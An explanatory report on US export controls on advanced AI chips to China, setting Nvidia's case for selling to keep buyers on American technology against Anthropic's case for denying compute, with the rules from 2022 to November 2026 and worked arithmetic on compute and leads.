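# Business Interest and Security Argument in Companies' Positions on AI Chip Export Controls

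## The export rules and the companies they affect

Export controls are government rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or that require a licence to do so. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep those chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. American companies disagree about them. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, wants to sell more of them to China. Anthropic, which trains AI models and competes with Chinese developers, wants the government to restrict those sales. Both companies cite national security, and both stand to gain from the policy they favour.

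### Chips, compute and licences

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. It contains thousands of small units that multiply and add numbers at the same time, and these operations make up most of a model's computation. Three Nvidia names recur in the dispute. The H200 is a full-strength data-centre chip, and Blackwell is the faster generation that followed it. The H20 is a slower chip related to the H200, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American limits so that the company could keep selling in China.

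BIS grades chips mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP. This is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000, which is about the H200's level.

Training an AI model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run such models. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. For 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one chip of the H200's class about 190 years. Ten thousand of these chips would take a week if they were fully busy, but no training run achieves that, so in practice they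 would take two or three weeks. Running the finished model also takes compute for every answer, so a developer's supply of chips limits how many customers it can serve.

Under a licence requirement, a company can still export if BIS, deciding together with other agencies, approves its application. The decision depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", the agencies refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case for an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its facts. The standard also affects how many applications companies submit. When BIS moved one class of chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) forecast 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

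The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, both to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country. It also covers chips that factories in Taiwan make for Nvidia, because those factories rely on American technology.

### Who sells what to whom

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell the machines that deposit, pattern, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. They sell to foundries (above all TSMC in Taiwan), which make chips to other companies' designs, and to other manufacturers, including Chinese ones. A machine sold to a Chinese manufacturer can produce chips for years, so BIS controls equipment under separate rules. Foreign suppliers complicate these controls, and some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales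 to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Nvidia and AMD design chips, pay a foundry to make them, and sell them to cloud companies, AI developers, server makers and governments. When BIS refuses a licence, the designer loses the sale. In China, the two American companies also compete with Huawei, which has its own AI chips.

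Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle buy chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Smaller operators in Southeast Asia and elsewhere do the same, and some rent to Chinese companies. Cloud companies therefore care more about where they can build data centres and whom they can serve from them than about whether Nvidia may ship chips to China.

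AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, train frontier models. They buy or rent compute and sell access to their models by subscription or per use. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An American developer that sells no chips loses no chip revenue to export controls, and the controls may hold back its Chinese rivals. It also competes with Chinese buyers for a limited supply of chips.

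A company can operate in more than one of these layers. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains the Gemini models, so its interest in a given rule can't be inferred from one of those businesses alone.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS issued the first controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, equipment for making them, and computers containing them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Nvidia's A100 was among the products China lost access to.

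On October 17, 2023, BIS released two more rules, one for chips and one for equipment. It said that together they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on November 17. It widened the range of controlled chips, so designers had to apply for licences or slow their products down further. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, in response.

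In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing and put controls on the trained parameters of some AI models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. In May 2025, as that period was ending, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half but was never applied.

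In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China by requiring a licence. In July, after Nvidia lobbied it, the administration told the company that shipments could resume, and it cleared AMD's MI308 as well. The government then announced a 15 percent fee on those sales, payable to the US Treasury, as Becher recounts.

On January 15, 2026, BIS moved applications to export the H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new standard applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the leading Blackwell chips do not. To get a license, an applicant must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments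 to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

Case-by-case review for the H200 is available only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS made explicit that a Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so on paper it has a better chance of getting the chip for a data centre in China.

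### Diversion, remote access and the rule of November 2026

A control on direct sales leaves Chinese companies at least two other ways to use American chips. One is diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a forbidden buyer or country after a sale that looked lawful. Diversion is already illegal but hard to catch. The other is remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. This was generally legal until November 2026. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

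As a result, a company headquartered in China could rent advanced chips abroad from another company but could not freely buy them. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to sell advanced chips to such a company even if the chips go to a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says BIS restated this on May 31, 2026, because its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left the older requirement in force. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* uses the typical example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre abroad.

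The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, involves both routes. Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, ABC News reported. The renting was permitted, but the diversion, if it happened, would be a crime, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The total number of chips diverted to China is uncertain. Senators pressed Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang about it at a hearing on December 3, 2026, and McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* discusses the questions that the hearing left open.

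On November 16, 2026, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, meaning that it takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI" because an executive order required the term. Unusually, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

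A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, not on where the data centre is.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 750 chips of the H200's class, far fewer than the tens of thousands used in frontier training. Morrison Foerster notes that the count covers all data centres linked to work as one, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. A centre that crosses the threshold by taking on the Chinese customer after its chips have arrived needs a licence at that point. BIS will review applications case by case. It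 exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick out products or posts for online shops and social media, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

A separate requirement covers chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It exempts chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the transactions are reported. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep filling a data centre in Malaysia without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American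 company that rented more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer would still fall under the data-centre requirement.

BIS also tightened the checks on foundries and packaging companies that handle advanced chips for designers in countries under a licence requirement. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

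The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on November 19, not immediately, as ABC News reported on November 16 in an Associated Press story. It gives 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to data centres that were already providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries before publication. Those that continue after that date without a licence "face future export restrictions". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licences, but the rule gives sellers of new chips no such period. Shipments already on their way have a conditional allowance of 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster, which also gives January 19, 2027 as the deadline for public comments. The firm regards some of what BIS asserts about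 the legality of older data-centre arrangements as contestable, so the legal position of deals made before the rule is not fully settled.

### Why a company holds a position, and whether it is right

Each of these rules moves money between companies. Nvidia regained a market when H20 sales resumed, and the exception for American firms gives American cloud companies an edge over local ones in five countries. Who profits from a rule is a separate question from whether the rule is good policy, and the two need different evidence.

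Nvidia's revenue, what it argued when that revenue rose or fell, and whether it has ever taken a public stance that cost it money all help explain why it favours selling to China. But whether those sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology depends on Chinese buyers, engineers and factories, not on Nvidia's views or motives. Likewise, Anthropic's views and motives don't determine whether withholding chips slows Chinese AI. Neither a company's financial interest in a claim nor its sincerity shows whether the claim is true.

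Motive has some bearing on the second question. When a company makes a claim that others cannot check, such as what its Chinese customers would buy if they could not buy from it, its stake in the answer is a good reason to give its word less weight. An argument built on public figures is different, because anyone can check them.

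## The case for selling: keep the world on American chips

The market-share argument holds that selling American chips abroad, including to China, keeps the world dependent on American technology. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He set out three principles in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3. He wrote that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also wrote that the country should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country, and that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate because they can help researchers examine and improve AI.

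The statement contains no request to sell chips to China, although Huang lists the approach to China among the questions on which people sincerely disagree. He had argued for such sales two days earlier, in prepared remarks to two House committees. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he argued that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards.

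Huang does not mention that the principle about open models benefits Nvidia commercially. A company that downloads an open-weight model has to buy or rent chips to run it, while one that rents a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic needs no chips of its own. Open-weight models therefore bring Nvidia customers beyond the few large AI developers.

### From a chip sale to dependence

The rest of the argument comes from Huang's speeches and interviews since May 2025. Its steps follow in order, each with the premise it relies on.

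1. Developers write software for the chips they have. About half the world's AI researchers are in China, Huang said in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025, and he called it "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". Enough American chips have to reach those researchers to shape what they build.
2. Once developers have written software for Nvidia's chips, moving it to another company's chips is expensive, largely because of Nvidia's CUDA software. The expense has to be large compared with what the buyer would gain by moving.
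3. Buyers who stay keep paying Nvidia, which spends part of the money on designing better chips. This assumes that Nvidia would do less research without the Chinese revenue.
4. If Washington bans the sales, Chinese developers carry on with Chinese chips. "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own," Huang said in May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. The assumption here is that Huawei and other Chinese companies can make more chips when demand for them rises.
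5. Huawei uses the revenue and experience from its home market to compete elsewhere. "Shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," Huang told investors that month, according to GamesBeat. Huawei must then have chips to spare for export, and foreign buyers must want them.

Huang concludes that the United States should compete in China, because a ban would cost it that market first and others later.

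The premise about research money looks weak for now. Nvidia's licensed H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending July 26, 2026, EconoTimes reported, so they fund very little research. A fully open market would bring in much more. Huang told reporters in May 2025 that China would be a $50 billion opportunity in 2026, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Even then, the extra revenue would speed up research only if Nvidia lacks money rather than engineers or foundry capacity.

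How much a chip ban helps Huawei depends more on how many chips Huawei can make. If it already sells every one, a ban on Nvidia's chips cannot raise its sales this year. It can only let Huawei charge more and give it a reason to build factories. How fast Huawei can build them depends on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment, so anyone who thinks those controls work has less reason to fear that a chip ban will help Huawei. Huang thinks that confidence is misplaced. On the same call, he told investors that American policy had assumed China could not make any chips.

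He also told the House committees that the United States must not repeat its mistake with 5G, the mobile network standard, and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". By the time of 5G, no large American company made complete mobile networks, so countries that wanted an alternative to Huawei had to buy from European or Korean suppliers. That is a good reason to have something to offer those countries, but it gives little reason to expect that sales inside China would hold Huawei back, since Ericsson and Nokia sold network equipment there for decades while Huawei overtook them.

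### How CUDA makes leaving expensive

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is the software programmers use to run general computation on the company's chips. It includes an extended version of the C++ programming language, a compiler that turns the code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of routines for common operations, such as multiplying large matrices or passing data between thousands of chips. Nvidia supports CUDA only on its own hardware.

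Most AI researchers don't write CUDA code. They work in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries and can call Huawei's instead. Besides changing a few lines of Python, engineers who switch to Huawei have to rewrite routines tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips, work out again how to split a model across thousands of processors, and find out why the results differ slightly. They also run into the kinds of faults that Nvidia's users found and reported years ago.

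A rough model shows why CUDA is better at keeping small users on Nvidia chips than at keeping the large ones that buy most of the chips. Suppose that moving a company's software to other chips costs F, once, and that those chips then save the company a fraction s of its spending on compute, C. Moving saves money if s × C is greater than F. With invented figures of $50 million for F and 10 percent for s, the break-even point is $500 million of compute. A start-up or a university laboratory spends less than that and would stay with Nvidia, while a Chinese internet company that spends billions would move, and Huawei has every reason to send engineers to help it.

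The same model explains why sellers fear a ban. If Huawei's chips are worse value, s is negative and no company switches by choice. A ban forces companies to switch and pay F. Their software then fits Huawei's chips, so they would have to pay again to switch back. Even if Washington lifts the ban after two years, its effects can last much longer. eWeek's *Jensen Huang* makes this point about the recent easing of restrictions, arguing that each customer that shifts to Huawei makes a Chinese return to Nvidia less certain. Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market.

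AI models that write code are probably reducing F. That makes it easier for companies to leave CUDA, but it would also make it cheaper for Chinese companies to return to American chips.

### Allies, older chips and the best chips

When Huang speaks of "the world", he covers three policies that a person can accept or reject separately.

| Policy | What has to be true | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|
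| Sell to allied and neutral countries | Buyers might otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers, and the chips and their computing power stay out of Chinese hands | Nvidia, AMD, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Trump administration |
| Sell older chips to China | Chinese companies prefer them to Huawei's, and the added compute does little harm | Nvidia, AMD, Howard Lutnick, David Sacks |
| Sell the best chips to China | Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia is worth more than the lead in compute that the United States gives up | Huang |

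Nvidia argued for sales to allied and neutral countries when the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule left the ban on China unchanged and exempted 18 close allies. It would have capped chip imports by most other countries, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*). Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would weaken American competitiveness and add nothing to security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned that it would cede markets to competitors. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the rest of the world would turn to other technologies if it could not fully adopt American ones.

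The argument is strongest for customers such as a bank in Warsaw, which is not racing the United States to build frontier models. Selling to it creates dependence without strengthening a rival. The remaining danger is that Chinese companies obtain the chips or the use of them. BIS introduced licences for five countries in November 2026 in response to that danger, which shows that even an administration keen to export sets limits outside China.

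A sale to China ties the buyer to American technology but also gives a rival's developers more compute. The case for selling to Poland does not address that tradeoff, so a person can accept that case entirely and still oppose every sale to China. Many in Washington seem to hold both positions. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that some officials were receptive to Huang's argument for selling to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but that he had failed to reverse the trend toward restricting sales to China.

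The two aims can conflict. Suppose Alibaba fills its data centres with Nvidia chips and uses them to sell its own models to customers in Brazil. Nvidia could fairly call that AI infrastructure built on American technology, but American cloud and model companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI would have lost business to Alibaba.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defended selling older chips to China when the H20 returned in July 2025. Lutnick said on CNBC that the United States should withhold its best products but sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Sacks argued that selling a weaker Nvidia chip could stop Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market and using it to grow abroad. AMD sought licences to sell its MI308 in China. The Semiconductor Industry Association had asked in 2023 for continued access to China,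 though it was referring to the market for commodity chips.

This compromise needs a chip that is good enough to beat Huawei's but too weak to help Chinese AI much. Such a chip may not exist for long, because as Huawei improves, Washington has to keep raising the limit or sales will dwindle. Washington allowed the H20 in 2025 and the faster H200 in 2026. Huang has asked for such changes, telling a podcast that conceding China had "largely backfired" and that policy "really needs to be dynamic", PC Gamer reported.

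Allowing sales of only older chips is also a weaker restriction than it sounds. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 against the H200's 16,000, so two or three H200s can do the arithmetic of one B200. They use more electricity and are harder to link together, but a buyer with enough of them can still train large AI models. The number of chips BIS allows therefore matters as much as the chip model, which is a reason for its cap on shipments to China at half the American volume.

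Huang goes further than Lutnick or Sacks did. Questioned under oath on December 1, 2026, he said that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to a summary by the committee chairmen, who are among his critics. The summary appears in the transcript index published with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Trump had earlier wanted to keep the most advanced Blackwell chips for American customers, according to the investor site Parameter.

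Huang's principle that America should get the best chips first does not rule these sales out. Once Nvidia supplies Americans with the generation after Blackwell, Blackwell is no longer the most advanced chip, and Americans have had it first. The principle covers the order of delivery and America's share, but does not limit how much computing power China ends up with. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, objected to thinking in these terms, saying the race is "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

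### The export programme for the American AI stack

The Trump administration has acted on the case for selling to friendly countries. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. The American AI stack means US chips, software, cloud services and models, offered abroad as one package. Under the programme, groups of companies offer complete packages that must include hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security and applications (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A foreign government can then get everything from American suppliers at once, and would have to replace several layers if it later wanted to stop using them.

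The department did not open the call for proposals until April 1, 2026, more than eight months after the order. Before that, in an October notice in the Federal Register (2025), it asked the public how to run the programme, including which foreign markets to target and how to judge proposals. It also planned a team of export officials and a website to connect American companies with "trusted foreign buyers", according to the law firm Baker Botts. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

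Companies still submitted 78 applications before the call closed, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November the department chose 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, as the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reported. American commercial diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages, and the companies get faster reviews of their export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. A place on the menu does not guarantee a sale, and the largest chip exports have come through deals between governments, such as the one with Qatar for tens of billions of dollars of chips, which the Commerce Department (2026) announced in November.

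The programme does not support selling in China. Commerce excludes Chinese companies and technologies from it, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible, as saying that American leadership depends on the ability "to export our AI to allies around the world".

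It is uncertain whether the AI exports programme will do much for American market share elsewhere. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use it as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If a country was going to rent from Microsoft regardless, putting a government label on the contract takes no customer from Huawei. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals, without offering the full stack. That makes the programme easier to use, but it gives up the bundling that was supposed to make customers stay and lets in more of the deals that companies would pursue anyway.

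### A customer who plans to leave

China has spent years investing billions in its own chip industry so that it can stop relying on foreign chips and equipment (Fortune, 2025). This is the main logical difficulty with the case for selling there, because a customer that has decided to replace its supplier is not locked in. Such a customer does depend on foreign chips to keep its AI developers working until domestic chips are ready, but it budgets for the cost of switching and chooses when to stop buying.

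Washington has tightened its rules repeatedly and reversed itself on the H20 within months, giving Chinese buyers more reasons to plan a switch away from American chips. Dependence gives the United States leverage only if it can threaten to withhold supply, and every threat encourages buyers to look elsewhere. Boasting about that dependence has the same effect. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders and helped turn officials against the H20.

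The best reply is that Beijing's plan depends on companies and engineers to carry it out. TechRepublic's *Nvidia CEO* quotes Huang as saying, "We also need to be in China to win their developers." An engineer who can get Nvidia's chips keeps writing for CUDA instead of spending the year finding faults in Huawei's software. Huawei then has fewer users and less revenue, so its replacement for CUDA matures later, and that delay has some value even if China eventually succeeds.

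This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of Huang's original claim. He argued that selling chips would create lasting dependence on American technology, not just delay the switch away from it. Washington would have to weigh a delay of perhaps a few years against whatever Chinese developers do with the chips in the meantime.

The reply also assumes that Chinese companies are free to choose. Huang has said that Beijing does not want Nvidia in China at the moment, and Chinese restrictions kept the company from selling all the H200s that Washington had licensed. Beijing can therefore admit American chips when Huawei cannot supply enough and block them when they would take Huawei's customers. The sales it allows would tend to be those that help Chinese AI most and hurt Huawei least. Beijing may misjudge this, and Chinese companies will press for more Nvidia chips than it wants to allow,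 so sales may still bring some delay, but Washington cannot secure that delay by granting licences alone.

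## The case for denial: keep advanced computing power from China

Anthropic wants Washington to refuse the licences that Nvidia seeks. Its compute-denial argument is that withholding advanced chips slows China's AI and so protects US security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

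He had been blunter in January, when the administration moved to allow H200 sales. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said at Davos, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Analytics India Magazine reported that he also questioned Huang's idea that selling chips abroad builds American influence. The comparison conveys how powerful Amodei expects AI to become, but a chip is not a weapon, and the case for withholding it depends on several claims. The first is that frontier AI needs vast compute. The second is that the best chips come from a supply chain that the United States and its allies can restrict, and China cannot yet make enough of its own. The third is that a lead in AI carries military and political weight, so the time gained by withholding chips matters.

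### Why chips are the thing to withhold

Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly smoothly across a wide range of tasks as they are trained with more compute. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates this with invented figures: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so the number of chips needed rises quickly. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, and experts expect that one frontier model could need millions by 2030.

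Anthropic acknowledges in *2028* (2026), its fullest statement of the argument, that Chinese AI developers have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data. American rules can do little about any of these. But chips are physical goods made in a handful of factories, so governments can count them and stop them at a border. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before he joined Anthropic, described chips to a Senate committee as the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

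The supply chain depends on American allies. Printing the finest circuits takes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only ASML sells them, and the Dutch government does not let it ship them to China. Chinese factories use an older generation of machines that must expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. They also cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

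Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans that puts Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. David Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow who served in both Trump administrations, compares individual chips. He estimates that Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and thinks it could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Both comparisons rely on product plans, which don't reliably predict how many working chips a factory will produce.

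Huang's warning about foreign markets holds only if Huawei has chips to spare. If the 4 percent estimate is about right, Huawei could not even replace the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers lose.

Denial can work even if some chips are smuggled. Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He accepted that people could hide $1 billion of trade, roughly the price of 50,000 chips, but thought that $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. Smuggling enough chips for one good-sized cluster is therefore consistent with his argument.

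### Why DeepSeek did not change the argument

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, apparently because investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. If they were right, export controls on chips would also matter less.

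Amodei answered that V3's training cost was ordinary. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars nine to twelve months before he wrote, while DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models by about a factor of two in compute. Multiplied together, these factors meant that V3 would have been on trend at about an eighth of the American models' cost.

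He also argued that developers do not pocket such savings. They spend the same money, or more, on a better model, because a better model is worth so much to them. His invented figures fit a simple formula:

score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(m × C)

Here C is spending in millions of dollars and m is the efficiency of the training method, which starts at 1. An American developer with $100 million scores 60 and a Chinese one with $10 million scores 40. If both learn a method that makes training four times as efficient, they score 72 and 52. The American lead is still 20 points because the method multiplies the effect of whatever chips a developer has. If only the Chinese developer knew the method, the gap would shrink to 8 points until the American developer learned it too, and DeepSeek published much of what it had found.

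Supporters of denial therefore say that efficient models strengthen their case. The same shipment of chips now yields a score of 52 instead of 40, so withholding it denies China more. Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also cites the DeepSeek episode as a reason for smarter controls.

The same arithmetic implies that denial can only delay China's access to any particular capability, a limit Amodei does not dwell on. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a model that takes a million chips today will take 250,000 in a year and about 62,000 the year after. At that rate, a country with 1/k as much compute catches up with today's frontier after roughly log(k) ÷ log(4) years, so a lead of 12 to 24 months requires between 4 and 16 times as much compute.

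Anthropic thinks a lead of that length is possible, and it cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightened its restrictions. An 11-fold advantage works out to a lead of about 21 months, so the two figures are consistent. This calculation assumes that both countries learn new methods at the same time and that China's stock of chips doesn't grow. If the stock doubled every year, the lead would shrink to about 14 months. American developers could lengthen the lead by keeping their methods secret.

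The actual lead is shorter. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models trailed by "several months or more" and that a shortage of compute held back Chinese developers, especially start-ups. Anthropic also puts the lead at several months at least, and says it is this small because of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and loopholes in the controls.

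DeepSeek's chips are weaker evidence about export controls than either side claimed. Amodei cited reports that the company had about 50,000, a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H100s would have been smuggled, since the rules had always banned them. DeepSeek could buy the H800s legally until October 2023, and the H20s were still legal, though he thought Washington should ban them. He took the mixture as a sign that Washington was closing the gaps one by one. But he also wrote that DeepSeek's resources were not much more limited than those of American companies. If so, the controls had not yet constrained DeepSeek, and its success did not show whether they work.

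### What the bought time is for

In a January 2025 essay, Amodei described two worlds that might exist by 2026 or 2027. If China obtained millions of chips, both it and the United States would have extremely capable models. He feared that China would then pull ahead, even if the two began as equals, because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and had the larger industrial base. Without those chips, China would not have such models, and only the United States and its allies would. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought even a temporary lead might become lasting.

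Anthropic's 2026 paper is more specific about the military danger. It says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Its main example is Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built the model first, the Communist Party would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure.

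The example shows how much a lead of a few months can matter in hacking, where a government can use a new model almost at once. Drones take longer to put to use. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that somebody still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Amodei would probably agree about the factories, since he fears parity because of China's industrial strength. The objection is still a reason not to treat every Chinese lead as a route to military domination. The security argument would be easier to test if Anthropic named the capabilities it has in mind.

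By September 2026 Amodei wanted developers in democratic countries to slow down so that safety work could keep pace, but only by an amount "limited by the lead" they held over authoritarian governments, as Shultz (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed by more, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them, run the same safety risks and gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. Chip controls and related measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A wider lead would let American companies slow down more for safety.

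Using a lead over China to make time for safety work appeals to people who care more about AI safety than about rivalry with China. But a country that is 18 months ahead and slows down by 18 months for safety work loses its military advantage. Amodei's two reasons for denial therefore depend on the same limited time, and he has not said how he would divide it between them.

### Holders with no chips or models to sell

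Many people outside the AI industry hold the same view. After the administration let H20 sales resume in 2025, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, calling the decision "a strategic misstep" (Phenomenal World, 2025). Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in that first term, co-wrote an op-ed with Amodei in January 2025 about the weakness of Huawei's chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

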